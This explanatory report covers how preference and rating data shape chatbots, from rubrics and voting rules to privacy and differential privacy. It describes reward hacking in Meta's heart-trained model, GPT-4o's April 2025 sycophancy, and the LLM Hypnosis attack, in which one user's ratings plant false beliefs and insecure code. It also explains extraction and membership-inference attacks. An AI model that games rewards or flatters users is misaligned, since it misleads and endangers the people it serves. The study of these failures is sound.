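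Individual raters preferred the answer with the higher CoVal score in a little over 60% of comparisons. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking more often, with CoVal-full ordering 75% of pairs the same way as the crowd and CoVal-core 76%. Disagreement among raters could explain the difference. If 70% of raters prefer the same answer in a typical pair, a score that matches the crowd on 75% of pairs would predict 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3, or 60%, of individual choices.

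So the criteria carry over to new answers and new people, though the test may overstate how well. On the four original answers, the scores matched the crowd's order for only 61% of pairs with CoVal-full and 58% with CoVal-core, even though the same people had written the criteria after reading those answers. Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two sets of answers are hard to compare. One possible explanation for the gap is that two of the three answers in the second study were attempts to improve the third. A generally better answer would probably meet more criteria and also please more raters, whether or not the raters cared about those criteria.

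Rubrics are more clearly useful for finding out why one model does better than another. In one prompt, a parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". GPT-5 Thinking met all four core criteria. The chat version of GPT-5 met two, because it didn't encourage the parent to express unconditional love and didn't provide a short script. The same rubric includes criteria for avoiding personal opinions and for affirming that same-sex relationships are morally legitimate. These are difficult to combine, and some parents would object to the second. People who read the rubric can notice the conflict and remove a criterion, whereas a reward model trained only on the rankings could learn the same conflict without anyone being able to find it.

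### What gets lost when rankings are merged

Suppose 100 patients rank three answers to the question about skipping a dose. Answer A explains the risks, B explains them and urges a call to the clinic, and C only says to call the clinic. Fifty-one patients want information most and rank the answers A, B, C. The other 49 want a referral in every case and rank them B, C, A.

The Borda count, a common way to combine rankings, here gives two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for a third.

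| Answer | Points from the 51 | Points from the 49 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 102 | 0 | 102 |
| B | 51 | 98 | 149 |
| C | 0 | 49 | 49 |

B wins easily, although a majority put A first and A would beat either of the others 51 to 49 in a head-to-head vote. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of work on voting and machine learning, notes that the Borda count can fail to select an option that wins every such vote.

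Standard preference training has the same property. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies raters who differ in ways that the training data doesn't record, such as income or illness. It proves that the reward model then ranks answers by their average win rate against all the alternatives, which is equivalent to a Borda count. In the example, A wins 51% of its comparisons, B 74.5% and C 24.5%, so training pushes the assistant towards B. The proof assumes plenty of data, with every pair of answers compared equally often.

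The reward model does this because it can give each answer only one score, which can't show that 51 people love A and 49 dislike it. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an invented assistant for college applicants. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students with low incomes. Training on their choices makes the assistant mention the grant less. Most users get slightly better answers, but students who need the grant may never hear of it.

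B may well be the better outcome for the patients. Everyone ranks it first or second, while nearly half rank A last. A group that likes group-aware consensus because it protects minorities would probably like this result too. But B wins only because C, which nobody ranked first, was included. If the office had shown only A and B, A would have won by 51 to 49. Whoever picks the sample answers can therefore change the winner without changing anyone's ranking.

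Members can also change the winner by misreporting their preferences. Suppose the 49 actually prefer B, then A, then C. If they say so, A wins by 151 points to 149, but if they falsely rank A last, B wins by 149 to 102. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that preference training gives raters this kind of incentive to misreport. A thousand strangers in OpenAI's study would have found it hard to coordinate, but two factions in an association could do so easily.

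Some methods make lying less useful, but they have drawbacks. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites a training method by Kleine Buening and colleagues that leaves people little to gain by lying. It also examines random dictatorship, in which the system picks one person at random and follows their ranking. Nobody gains by lying, because a person's ranking matters only if they are picked. But if the assistant picked a new person for every question, it would give answer A 51% of the time and B 49%, and two patients who asked the same thing could get different advice.

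Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a more modest remedy, in which the reward model estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of one. The operator can tell from a wide range that people disagree or that something is missing from the data. The range doesn't determine whose view should win, but the office would at least know which answers to bring back to the members.

### How much a choice matters

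Rankings also leave out how strongly people feel. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much harm this can do. They assume that each person gets some benefit u, between 0 and 1, from each answer, and chooses between two answers with probability

P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(A) − u(B))))

This is the formula behind the reward model, except that each person now has their own values of u. The number β describes how reliably people choose what benefits them. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average benefit any model could have provided to the average benefit the trained model provides. A distortion of 2 means people could end up with half the average benefit that was possible.

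Suppose β is 5, so that someone who gets the full benefit from one answer and nothing from the other picks the better one 99% of the time. Thirty of the 300 patients take a second drug. An answer that warns about mixing the two has a benefit of 1 for them and 0 for everyone else. The other 270 would get a benefit of 0.044 from an answer with a friendlier ending, which does nothing for the thirty. If all 300 compare the two answers, each is picked half the time, because the large group's weak preference cancels out the small group's strong one. Nobody could tell from the totals that the warning provides an average benefit of 0.1, about 2.5 times as much as the friendlier ending.

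Gölz and colleagues prove that no training method can fully avoid the problem. If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. Standard preference training can do worse. Even without other constraints, the best guarantee they prove for it is the square of that number, or about 6.4. Developers normally also keep the model close to where it started, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with β. The reward model fits the answers that people compared often at the expense of those they compared rarely, and the limit on how far the model may move can force it to choose among the rare ones. These are worst cases that the researchers constructed mathematically, so a real assistant could do much better.

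An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee on average benefit. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in pairwise choices. With the 100 patients and no limit on how far the model may move, it would always give answer A, since A beats both of the others, even though 49 patients like A least.

Asking people how much they care, as CoVal does with its scale from −10 to +10, supplies some of the missing information but also invites them to exaggerate. Another approach is to give different groups different answers instead of one shared default. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method that does this and limits the distortion for every group at once, even when the groups overlap. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated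 comparison per person, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning.

With this method, the thirty patients could get their warning and the others their friendlier ending. But the system needs data on which groups a person belongs to, both during training and whenever it answers. The thirty would have to tell the operator that they take the second drug, and the association would no longer have one assistant that behaves the same way for everyone. The guarantee is also weaker for small groups, because fewer people contribute comparisons.

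### Letting members test their own rules

Members can keep more control if they write the instructions themselves and use sample answers to test them. Kuo, Seering and colleagues (*Botender*, 2026) built a system for doing this on Discord, a chat platform where each community has its own server. Members give a bot tasks, each with a trigger (when to act) and an action (what to do). On a server for fans of an indie band, for example, the bot tells anyone who shows interest in T-shirts or records where to buy them.

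When someone proposes a new task or changes an old one, the software generates made-up situations and shows how the bot would respond. Members give each response a thumbs up or down, discuss it in a linked thread and edit the instructions. After every edit the software reruns the saved cases, so members can check that a fix for one problem hasn't brought back another. By default, a proposal needs three votes in favour before anyone can put it into use, and members must judge at least one case before they vote.

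The software designs its cases to expose problems in the instructions. It looks for ambiguous phrases, wording that is too narrow, and instructions that might harm the community, for instance by discouraging newcomers. When it finds a possible problem, one language model writes a message that should expose it, the bot replies, and another language model checks whether the exchange shows the problem. The software then picks five cases from those that pass. If the patients wrote "refer urgent questions to the clinic", it might invent a message sent on a Sunday evening by someone who has missed two doses. Members might then discover that they disagree about what counts as urgent.

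To test the cases themselves, Kuo and colleagues showed each of 90 people one of nine sets of bot instructions. Each person rated five of Botender's cases and five ordinary test cases, in random order. Botender's cases scored higher for revealing ways to improve the instructions, at 4.1 against 3.5, and for showing behaviour that people might disagree about, at 3.9 against 3.2. Most participants also said that Botender's cases revealed more problems. The study measured opinions about the cases and did not test whether the instructions improved.

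The researchers then gave the system to 31 people on six Discord servers for five days. The servers ranged from a group of five friends to a student organisation with 429 members. Participants made 137 proposals, saved 800 cases and put 69 tasks into use. The software generated 95% of the saved cases. Participants said 59% of their edits responded to a particular case and 37% to a general concern.

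The cases also changed what people approved. One group of friends had proposed a joke bot that gaslights people, but hesitated once they saw that its replies dismissed users' feelings. On another server, members accepted a task that mentioned religion because they saw in the cases that the bot handled it appropriately.

The trial is weaker evidence of whether communities would keep doing this, because the researchers paid each participant $100 and required everyone to create or edit at least one proposal a day. Thirty of the 31 said they would like to continue, but the groups in CIP's Community Models finished their constitutions and then often didn't use the chatbots much.

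Participation was also low. The six servers had 594 members in total, and only the 31 participants designed the bots. On the largest server, three votes were enough to change how the bot treated 429 people. Communities can raise that threshold, and the patients should, because three votes would be 1% of the association. A simple majority decides whether each test case counts as good or bad, which gives a minority no protection. The software tests each task on its own, so it doesn't look for conflicts between tasks. Participants asked for a way to find them.

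Botender can also expose a private question by accident. Members can try out messages in a test area, and if someone turns one of these exchanges into a proposal, the software automatically attaches the exchange, where every member can see it. A patient who tested the assistant with her own situation could end up sharing it with the whole association. The office could prevent this by asking members to rewrite the case before they submit it.

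### Requests nobody thought to invent

OpenAI's study, CoVal, and Botender all depend on invented requests, which may not resemble what people really ask. The prompts in CoVal cover twelve sections of the Model Spec that OpenAI considered open to different opinions. Participants could disagree with the company about those sections, but they couldn't point out an important subject it had left out. Similarly, an office that has never heard of patients stretching their prescriptions won't write a sample request about it.

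The source of the requests measurably affects which topics a data set covers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compares three data sets of people's choices between answers. The examples in one of them, HH-RLHF, are mostly about facts, while another, Community Alignment, has relatively more about morals, relationships and how people see themselves. A model trained on HH-RLHF would learn little about how people want it to respond to someone who feels ashamed.

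Realistic requests might not solve the problem either. Zent, Khadar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Online Communities as Collaborative Testbeds for Collective Alignment* that people judge differently outside the situation where they would use the answer. A patient comparing four replies on a quiet afternoon may prefer the thorough one, but at two in the morning, after a missed dose, she may want a single sentence. People's standards also change as they see more answers, which a one-off survey can't track.

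CoVal's validation study doesn't address this objection. It used new answers and some new raters, but all 140 prompts came from the original set. Nobody has yet shown that criteria written for invented requests predict what people want when they make their own.

The best argument for invented requests is that they can cover subjects nobody would raise in person. If the office describes a fictional patient who cuts tablets in half to make them last, the forty members who stretch their own prescriptions can help decide how the assistant should respond without admitting that they do the same. Someone has to suggest the case first, but that could be a pharmacist or a member using an anonymous form.

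Botender's generated cases help only partly with this, because the software starts from phrases in an instruction that someone has already proposed. One participant praised it for producing scenarios he "may not have thought of" himself, and its cases can show that a rule about missed doses is too vague. But if nobody proposes a rule about the cost of the drug, the software is unlikely to generate a case about a patient who can't afford it.

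Zent and colleagues suggest working inside existing online communities, where members already argue over concrete cases and can revisit them and change their judgements. This would make the requests more realistic. Researchers could also use a community's existing rules and discussions to answer some of the questions they would otherwise ask its members. If the patients have a forum, the office could take its sample requests from there. It would still miss the questions that members ask the assistant because they don't want to post them on the forum.

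Real conversations contain those questions, and in February 2025 OpenAI planned to add cases from real-world use to the prompts on which it tests its models against the Spec. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes revising the Spec itself in response to what the company learns from deployment. Drawing on real use is the most direct answer to the objection, but it gives up the main advantage of invented requests, because a person or a program has to read what people wrote.

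## Training on ratings from people's own conversations

Most chatbots have buttons for marking an answer good or bad. If a patient asks about a missed dose and clicks thumbs down on the reply, the company can use her rating when it next trains the model. She is judging the answer at the moment she needs it, but rating it also lets the company use what she wrote.

### From a click to a new default

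The model runs on the operator's computers, so the operator receives a user's question as soon as she sends it, before she rates anything. Her rating changes what the operator does with the question afterwards.

Software logs the rating with the answer and the conversation that led up to it. Other software then filters out spam, abuse and ratings that look like noise. The operator can use the remaining data to train a reward model, or turn it into pairs of better and worse answers for direct preference optimisation. The operator then tests the new version and releases it to everyone, including people who have never rated an answer.

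Training on thumbs-up ratings also requires the text of the conversations, because the model has to learn which answers to which questions people like. But the association's office could compare two system prompts without reading any conversations, by giving each prompt to half its members and counting the thumbs-up. The office would learn which prompt members preferred, though not why.

### What users can refuse

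*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the privacy policies in force at Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2025. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some offered no way to opt out. Opting out has since become easier. By September 2026, stopping several of the main chatbots from training on future conversations took about a minute, according to Begeek's *Données personnelles* (2026).

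But rating an answer usually overrides the opt-out. Mireshghallah and Li found this exception at OpenAI in 2025, and it appears in OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and the help pages of X and xAI (2025).

| Chatbot | How to refuse training | What a rating hands over after a refusal |
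|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A setting, or Temporary Chat | The entire conversation |
| Gemini | Turning off "Keep activity", or a temporary chat | The feedback and the last 24 hours of chats, with any files in them; Google keeps what its staff review for up to three years |
| Claude | A setting, or an incognito chat | The entire conversation, which Anthropic keeps for up to five years |
| Grok | A setting, or Private Chat where available | The feedback and, on X, the conversation |

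Google's exception is the broadest, since a patient who rates a recipe in the evening may also share the questions she asked about her medication that morning. Anthropic keeps rated conversations for up to five years, an improvement on its earlier limit of ten. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says the company separates a rated conversation from the user's ID before using it and doesn't combine it with the user's other conversations.

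Meta's rules depend on the country. Fortune (2025) reported that the company promised to honour every objection that users in the European Union submitted by form. Opting out is not retroactive under any of the terms that address the question. When a Claude user opts out, Anthropic stops using their stored chats in future training, but the chats remain part of any training already under way and any model already trained.

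Business accounts are more protective by default, but a rating can override that default too. OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' conversations unless the organisation opts in. When a user of Anthropic's commercial products clicks the thumb button, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. The association's office could sign up for such an account believing that nothing its members write will be used for training, but any member could remove that protection from her own conversation with one click. If the office built its own page with a rating button, the ratings would go to the office instead. That would protect the patient from the hosting company's training, but two people who might know her would have the conversations she rated.

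A member who opts out also gives up her influence over the model. Patients who ask about sexual desire or hiding their illness from an employer probably have the most reason to opt out and avoid the rating buttons. The ratings would then provide little information about the questions that made real conversations worth using.

### Learning from hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained on reactions to its Meta AI chatbot. The researchers wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, easy to read as positive or negative, and linked to people coming back. They compared thumbs-up, thumbs-down and the heart that a user can add by holding a finger on a message, and chose the heart. Users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week,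 compared with 5% higher odds for the same difference in thumbs-up.

Return visits are a questionable measure of how well an assistant has served someone. A patient who gets a clear answer about her dose may have no reason to use the assistant again for a month.

Users gave hearts to only about one message in a thousand, so the researchers oversampled answers with hearts to make up a tenth of their million examples. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the latest request, the answer, and whether the user had added a heart. An answer that a user liked but didn't mark counted the same as one the user hated. A small model learned from these examples to estimate the probability that an answer would get a heart. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from live users.

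They then trained three versions of a larger model. All three used a helpfulness reward weighted at 0.7 and a safety reward weighted at 0.3, both based on expert annotators' judgements. The versions differed in the weight on predicted hearts. Each then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Measure | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts from live users | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
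| Helpfulness score | Baseline | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase was from about 1,000 hearts per million answers to about 1,280, with the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The model's tone became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks.

The goodbyes are an instance of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the score was supposed to measure. People often add a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model learned to say goodbye, and with the highest weight it did so repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish.

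Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. That could matter a great deal to the patients, because when someone writes that she has missed two doses, the most useful reply may be to ask which drug and how long ago. The reward model also gave justified refusals lower scores, because people seldom add a heart to a refusal. Removing unsafe examples from its training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward, but safety scores still fell in both versions.

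Meta's researchers set the most important number, the weight given to users' hearts, and users had no say in it. The researchers compared the results of different weights and judged that 0.1 struck a healthy balance. That was sensible, since 0.3 made the model noticeably worse.

The method also needs far more people than most communities have. If each of the 300 patients gets 50 answers a month and adds hearts as often as Meta's users did, the association will collect 15 hearts a month. At that rate, it would take more than 500 years to collect the 100,000 in Meta's training set. Simply counting the hearts each version gets works little better. Even with a million prompts for each version, the 95% confidence interval for Meta's smaller gain ran from under 1% to nearly 19%.

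### Learning from complaints

People complain in words much more often than they click on hearts. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), Jin, Xu and colleagues used a language model to classify the user messages in WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. In about 27% of the messages, users retried a request with feedback, such as a clarification or a request for more detail. They expressed praise or satisfaction in 1.25%. After the fifth turn of a conversation, 83% of the messages were retries with feedback.

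A complaint also contains the reason for it. Jin and colleagues used this in a method they call user-guided rewrites. A model reads its earlier answer and the user's complaint, and writes a better answer. The rewrite and the original form a pair, with the rewrite as the preferred answer, and direct preference optimisation adjusts the weights to increase

log σ(β × [log(p(better) / p₀(better)) − log(p(worse) / p₀(worse))])

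Here p is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, and p₀ is the probability assigned by a frozen copy of the starting model. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the same curve that links scores to choices in a reward model, and β controls how sharply the training responds to each pair. At the start p equals p₀, so the bracket is zero and σ is 0.5. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the rewrite while halving that of the original, σ rises to 0.8. As σ approaches 1, further changes in these probabilities improve the training objective less.

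The researchers also had a model summarise each user's preferences from that person's past conversations, and gave the summary to the model during training. For requests that drew no complaint, the model wrote 64 answers, a reward model scored them using the user's summary, and the researchers paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers.

Another language model judged whether the user would prefer the tested model's answer or ChatGPT's original. The starting model, a small version of Llama, won 32.5% of the comparisons. After training on user-guided rewrites, it won 52.0%, or 54.9% when it was also given a summary of the user. Ten people who each judged 50 exchanges also preferred the trained model to the starting one about 73% of the time.

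Much of that gain didn't depend on users' complaints. When the model rewrote its answers without seeing the complaints, training on the results still raised its win rate to 46.3%, so the complaints account for roughly 6 of the 20 points. They might contribute more in a live system, where they would be about the model's own answers. In this study, they were about ChatGPT's answers, which the researchers had replaced with Llama's to avoid training on ChatGPT's text.

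Filtering made a bigger difference. The researchers discarded any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original, along with other low-quality examples. Without this step, the improvement shrank from more than 20 points to 2.5. Raw feedback from real users is evidently very noisy, but the filter also takes some control away from them. Jin and colleagues count signals that don't fit common expectations as a kind of noise. If a patient complains that the assistant keeps telling her to see a doctor she can't afford, a reward model trained on other people's preferences might score the rewrite below the original, and the filter would then discard her complaint.

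The loss of privacy is greater than with a thumbs-up, because summarising a user's preferences means reading her whole history. A user who complains is trying to get a better answer, and may not know that her complaint is used for training. However, OpenAI's opt-out covers ordinary conversation but not feedback such as a thumbs-up, so a user who has opted out can complain in words with less risk of the conversation being used for training.

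### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Ratings from ChatGPT users helped produce behaviour that OpenAI had to withdraw within days, as the company explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's main model, and OpenAI had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each update, the company used reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which covered whether answers were correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec, and liked by users. The weight given to each signal shaped how the finished model behaved.

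The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and others concerned memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

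OpenAI's tests before the release missed this. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compares two versions on live users, the small group who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive test results and released it.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The company had just trained the model to earn more thumbs-up, so those ratings would likely improve whether the answers had become better or only more pleasing.

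The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then said it would treat problems with behaviour and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was only a tester's impression. It added evaluations for sycophancy, planned an optional early-testing phase for volunteers, and promised to announce even subtle updates. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. It also acknowledged that one default couldn't suit all 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week, and said it was exploring broader, democratic feedback on the defaults.

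It isn't clear how much the ratings were to blame. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it hasn't published a comparison with the same update without the new signal. But Meta's experiment varied only the weight on hearts, and it also produced a warmer model that was less helpful.

Users did not have to be dishonest or careless in either case. Suppose a patient tells the assistant that she plans to stop her tablets for a week because they make her tired. The assistant could sympathise and call the plan understandable, or it could explain why stopping suddenly is dangerous. If 60% of patients in her position prefer the sympathetic answer, training will make the assistant more sympathetic towards every such plan. Yet if members voted on whether the assistant should approve of their plans to stop treatment, hardly anyone would vote for it, and many of those who had preferred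 the sympathetic answer would vote against it.

Each user answered a narrow question about one reply, and could not see how the assistant was answering everyone else or how the combined ratings were changing it.

### One person's ratings

Ratings can also change what a model presents as fact, and a determined person can exploit this. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), a study from MIT, tested such an attack in simulation on two open models with 7 billion parameters. The attacker is an ordinary user who can write requests and rate the answers but can't write the answers or edit the training data directly. The model must therefore produce a false statement before the user can approve it, and the study showed that a user can get it to do this often enough for the attack to work.

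In the main experiment, the researchers tried to make the model believe in an animal that doesn't exist, using a training set of 2,000 ratings, 10% of which were tainted. Before the attack, the model picked the false description in 5% of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards it did so in 51% or 65%, depending on how the attacker had worded the requests. An attacker who could put examples directly into the training data reached 97%. General ability hardly changed in any of these cases, so a standard knowledge test alone would not have revealed the attack.

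The attack also worked with false financial news, raising how often the model chose the false claim from 34% to about 81%. The number of tainted ratings mattered more than their share of the total. A hundred were enough for a statistically significant effect. The success rate was still 73% when the researchers mixed tainted ratings with a hundred times as many ordinary ones, up to 10,000.

Multiple-choice questions make the attack look stronger than it would be in conversation, because they show the model the false answer. When the researchers asked open questions about the invented animal or the financial news, the model mostly relied on what it had known before. Even after training on 10,000 ratings, half of them tainted, it gave the false answer only 16% of the time. Insecure code was the exception. With the usual 10% of ratings tainted, the model wrote code with the security flaw in 60%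 of open-ended tasks, perhaps because it already knew the flawed pattern and only had to learn to prefer it.

The training method also made a large difference. The main results come from a method that learns from single thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. With direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of responses, the figures for the invented animal were about 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. These are far lower than the main results, although Hillel and colleagues call the two methods' results comparable. The study also used small open models, a narrow range of false claims and none of the safeguards that commercial operators may have. It shows that the attack is possible, but provides little evidence of how easily someone could use it against ChatGPT.

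One member can skew the ratings more easily in a small group. If the 300 patients receive 15,000 answers a month and rate 1% of them, the office collects 150 ratings. A member who wants the assistant to recommend her brother's pharmacy could add 300 more by rating ten answers a day, and her ratings would then make up two thirds of the total.

### Limits on influence and the cost to anonymity

The simplest remedy is to cap the number of ratings each account can contribute. With a cap of five a month, the pharmacist's sister could supply at most 5 of about 155 ratings from one account. She would need twenty accounts to get a hundred ratings into one month's training.

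Capping how much each person contributes need not make the model worse. Jin and colleagues found that training on conversations from 1,268 people produced a better model than training on the same amount of data from ten people. Differential privacy also starts by limiting each person's contribution, then adds noise to make the limit a mathematical guarantee.

But the operator can enforce a cap only if it can tell which ratings come from the same person. Anthropic separates rated conversations from user IDs before using them, and Google disconnects reviewed feedback from the user's account. Both steps protect the user's identity from the people who do the training, but they also make it impossible to tell from the separated data whether 200 suspicious ratings came from 200 people or one. An operator can avoid some of this problem by counting each person's ratings before removing the names,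 so that the account system records who rated something and the training team sees only the text. If the team later discovers an attack, though, it can't find the attacker's other ratings, and the text may still identify a person.

One person can also open several accounts unless the operator checks identities, but then nobody is anonymous to the operator. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* notes that since July 2026 the company may ask consumers to confirm their age or identity, for safety and security rather than to count ratings. A patient who wants to ask about a stigmatised symptom might stop using the assistant if it required an identity check.

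Anonymous users can also have less control over their data. According to xAI's FAQ from May 2025, people who use Grok without logging in can't opt out of training in some regions outside the European Union and the United Kingdom. The company stores what they write anonymously, so it has no account on which to record an opt-out.

The association could do better than a large company here, because it already knows who its members are. At the annual conference, each member could draw a sealed envelope containing sixty single-use codes, enough for five ratings a month for a year. The office would know that every code belonged to a member, but not which member, and the codes wouldn't link one member's ratings to each other. Members would also need to use the assistant without personal accounts, because a login would identify them. A member could still collect other people's unused codes, and the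 office couldn't trace and remove a cheat's earlier ratings.

No limit on each person's influence would have prevented the GPT-4o episode, because the ratings presumably came from many people who rated sincerely. Under a cap, a hundred people who like flattery still have a hundred legitimate votes. Only testing the finished model can catch that problem, and the tests have to cover the right things. A general knowledge test missed the invented animal, and OpenAI's evaluations missed sycophancy. The patients' office would need questions about the drug with answers a pharmacist has approved. It would also need to write messages from fictional members with bad plans and check whether the assistant talks them out of those plans.

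Having people review the ratings could stop an attack earlier, but the reviewers would have to read the conversations. Google already has people review feedback, and it asks users not to enter anything confidential that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. That advice is reasonable for a general chatbot, but patients who followed it couldn't use their chatbot for much.

The office could instead treat a newly trained version as a proposal. It would give the old and new models the same invented requests, so no real conversation would have to appear, then show members both sets of answers and release the new model only if they approved. Members who had chosen sympathetic answers one at a time would see the assistant sympathise with many dangerous plans, and could vote against it. The office can do this only if it controls the training, because a hosting company releases its own updates without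 a members' vote. Even a careful comparison of sample answers is also unlikely to show members whether the new model can reproduce something one of them wrote in private.

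## Adding noise so that no one's contribution can be identified

If the association trained its assistant on members' conversations and then deleted the conversations, the assistant could still repeat parts of them. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) got OLMo 2, whose developers publish its training data, to do this by giving it only the markers that open a user's turn. Developers introduce these markers in fine-tuning, so OLMo 2 continued with text much like its fine-tuning examples. One output was a multiple-choice arithmetic question from the training data, with the same correct answer and nearly the same working but different wrong options. Standard tests for copying would have missed this match because they compare texts character by character. Barbero and colleagues estimate that such tests undercount the recoverable data at least tenfold.

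Another model, trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, repeated some of them word for word. This surprised the researchers, because reinforcement learning rewards a model's answers and doesn't directly train it to predict the questions.

These were exercises and instructions, and texts that resembled others in the training data were the most likely to reappear. An unusual conversation may therefore be harder to recover this way. The attack also requires control over the markers. Commercial chatbots normally don't allow this, but anyone who downloaded the association's model would have that control.

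It is easier to check whether a model learned from a text that the attacker already has. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, did this for preference training. Their attacker knows a request and its two answers, and has a reference model, such as a copy of the model from before preference training. The attacker measures how much more likely each answer has become:

score = p(better) / p₀(better) − p(worse) / p₀(worse)

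Here p is the probability under the trained model and p₀ the probability under the reference model. A high score suggests that the comparison was in the training data. The researchers tested this on Mistral-7B, using questions and answers from a programming site. After direct preference optimisation, a comparison from the training data outscored one from outside it 93% of the time. After reinforcement learning with a reward model, the figure was 52%, close to chance. In reinforcement learning, the comparisons influence the main model only through the reward model.

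The attack worked far less well on film reviews, succeeding 56% of the time even after direct preference optimisation. The researchers think the task was easy enough that the model didn't need to memorise examples. Their theory also predicts a higher risk for smaller data sets, such as one from 300 patients. An insurer who obtained one patient's message could use such an attack to find out whether its author belonged to the association. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) still lists detection and memorisation among the risks of preference training.

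### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits both risks by making the training partly random. Let M be a procedure that turns a data set into a random output, such as a trained model, and let D and D′ be data sets that differ in one record. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

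If δ is zero, replacing one patient's record with another can make any outcome at most e^ε times as likely, where ε is the privacy budget. The outcome could be the model reproducing the patient's message, or someone succeeding with an attack that hasn't been invented yet. The factor e^ε is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, 2.7 when ε is 1, and almost 3,000 when ε is 8, which is hardly a limit.

The δ allows for a small probability that the limit fails, and it has to be much smaller than one divided by the number of people. Otherwise the office could pick one of the 300 patients at random, publish her whole conversation, and still meet the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/300.

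The guarantee doesn't hide facts about the group. If the assistant learns that the illness often causes a loss of sexual desire, an employer who knows that someone has the illness can draw conclusions about her even if she never used the assistant.

### A poll with random answers

Randomised response is one of the simplest private procedures. Suppose the office wants to know how many members have stretched a prescription because they couldn't afford it. Each member tosses two coins in private. If both land heads, she gives the opposite of her true answer, and otherwise she tells the truth.

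Members therefore answer truthfully with probability 3/4. Someone who has stretched her prescription is three times as likely to say yes as someone who hasn't, so e^ε is 3, ε is ln 3 (about 1.1), and δ is 0.

If 40 of the 300 have done it, the office can expect 30 of them to say yes, along with 65 of the other 260. It corrects for the false answers with

estimated share = 2 × (share who said yes) − 1/2

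With 95 yeses, this gives 13.3%, or 40 people. But only 30 of those 95 have stretched a prescription, so learning that a particular neighbour said yes should raise one's estimate for her from 13% to 32%, which is grounds for suspicion but far from proof. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this limit for choices between answers. The odds can change by at most a factor of e^ε, no matter how an observer analyses the output.

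The office doesn't learn anyone's true answer, so this method keeps answers private from the operator as well as from other members. The estimate is less accurate, though, because the number of false answers varies by chance. In 95% of such polls, the noise alone would move the estimate by up to 29 people, or about 10 percentage points, either way. The office could conclude that as few as 11 members stretch their prescriptions, or as many as 69. Among 30,000 members, the same noise would move the result by only about 1 point.

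Noise of this size can also reverse a vote. Suppose the office adopts any rule that gets more than half the votes, and 55% of the 300 members support one. About one time in six, the corrected result would fall below half, and the office would reject a rule that most members want. Repeating the vote might produce the opposite decision even if nobody changed their mind.

The office could get a much more accurate result if members trusted it with their true answers. It would count them and add noise once, to the total. With the same budget and Laplace noise, a standard type, the published number would be within 3 of the true one 95% of the time. In this example, hiding members' answers from the office too makes the error about ten times larger.

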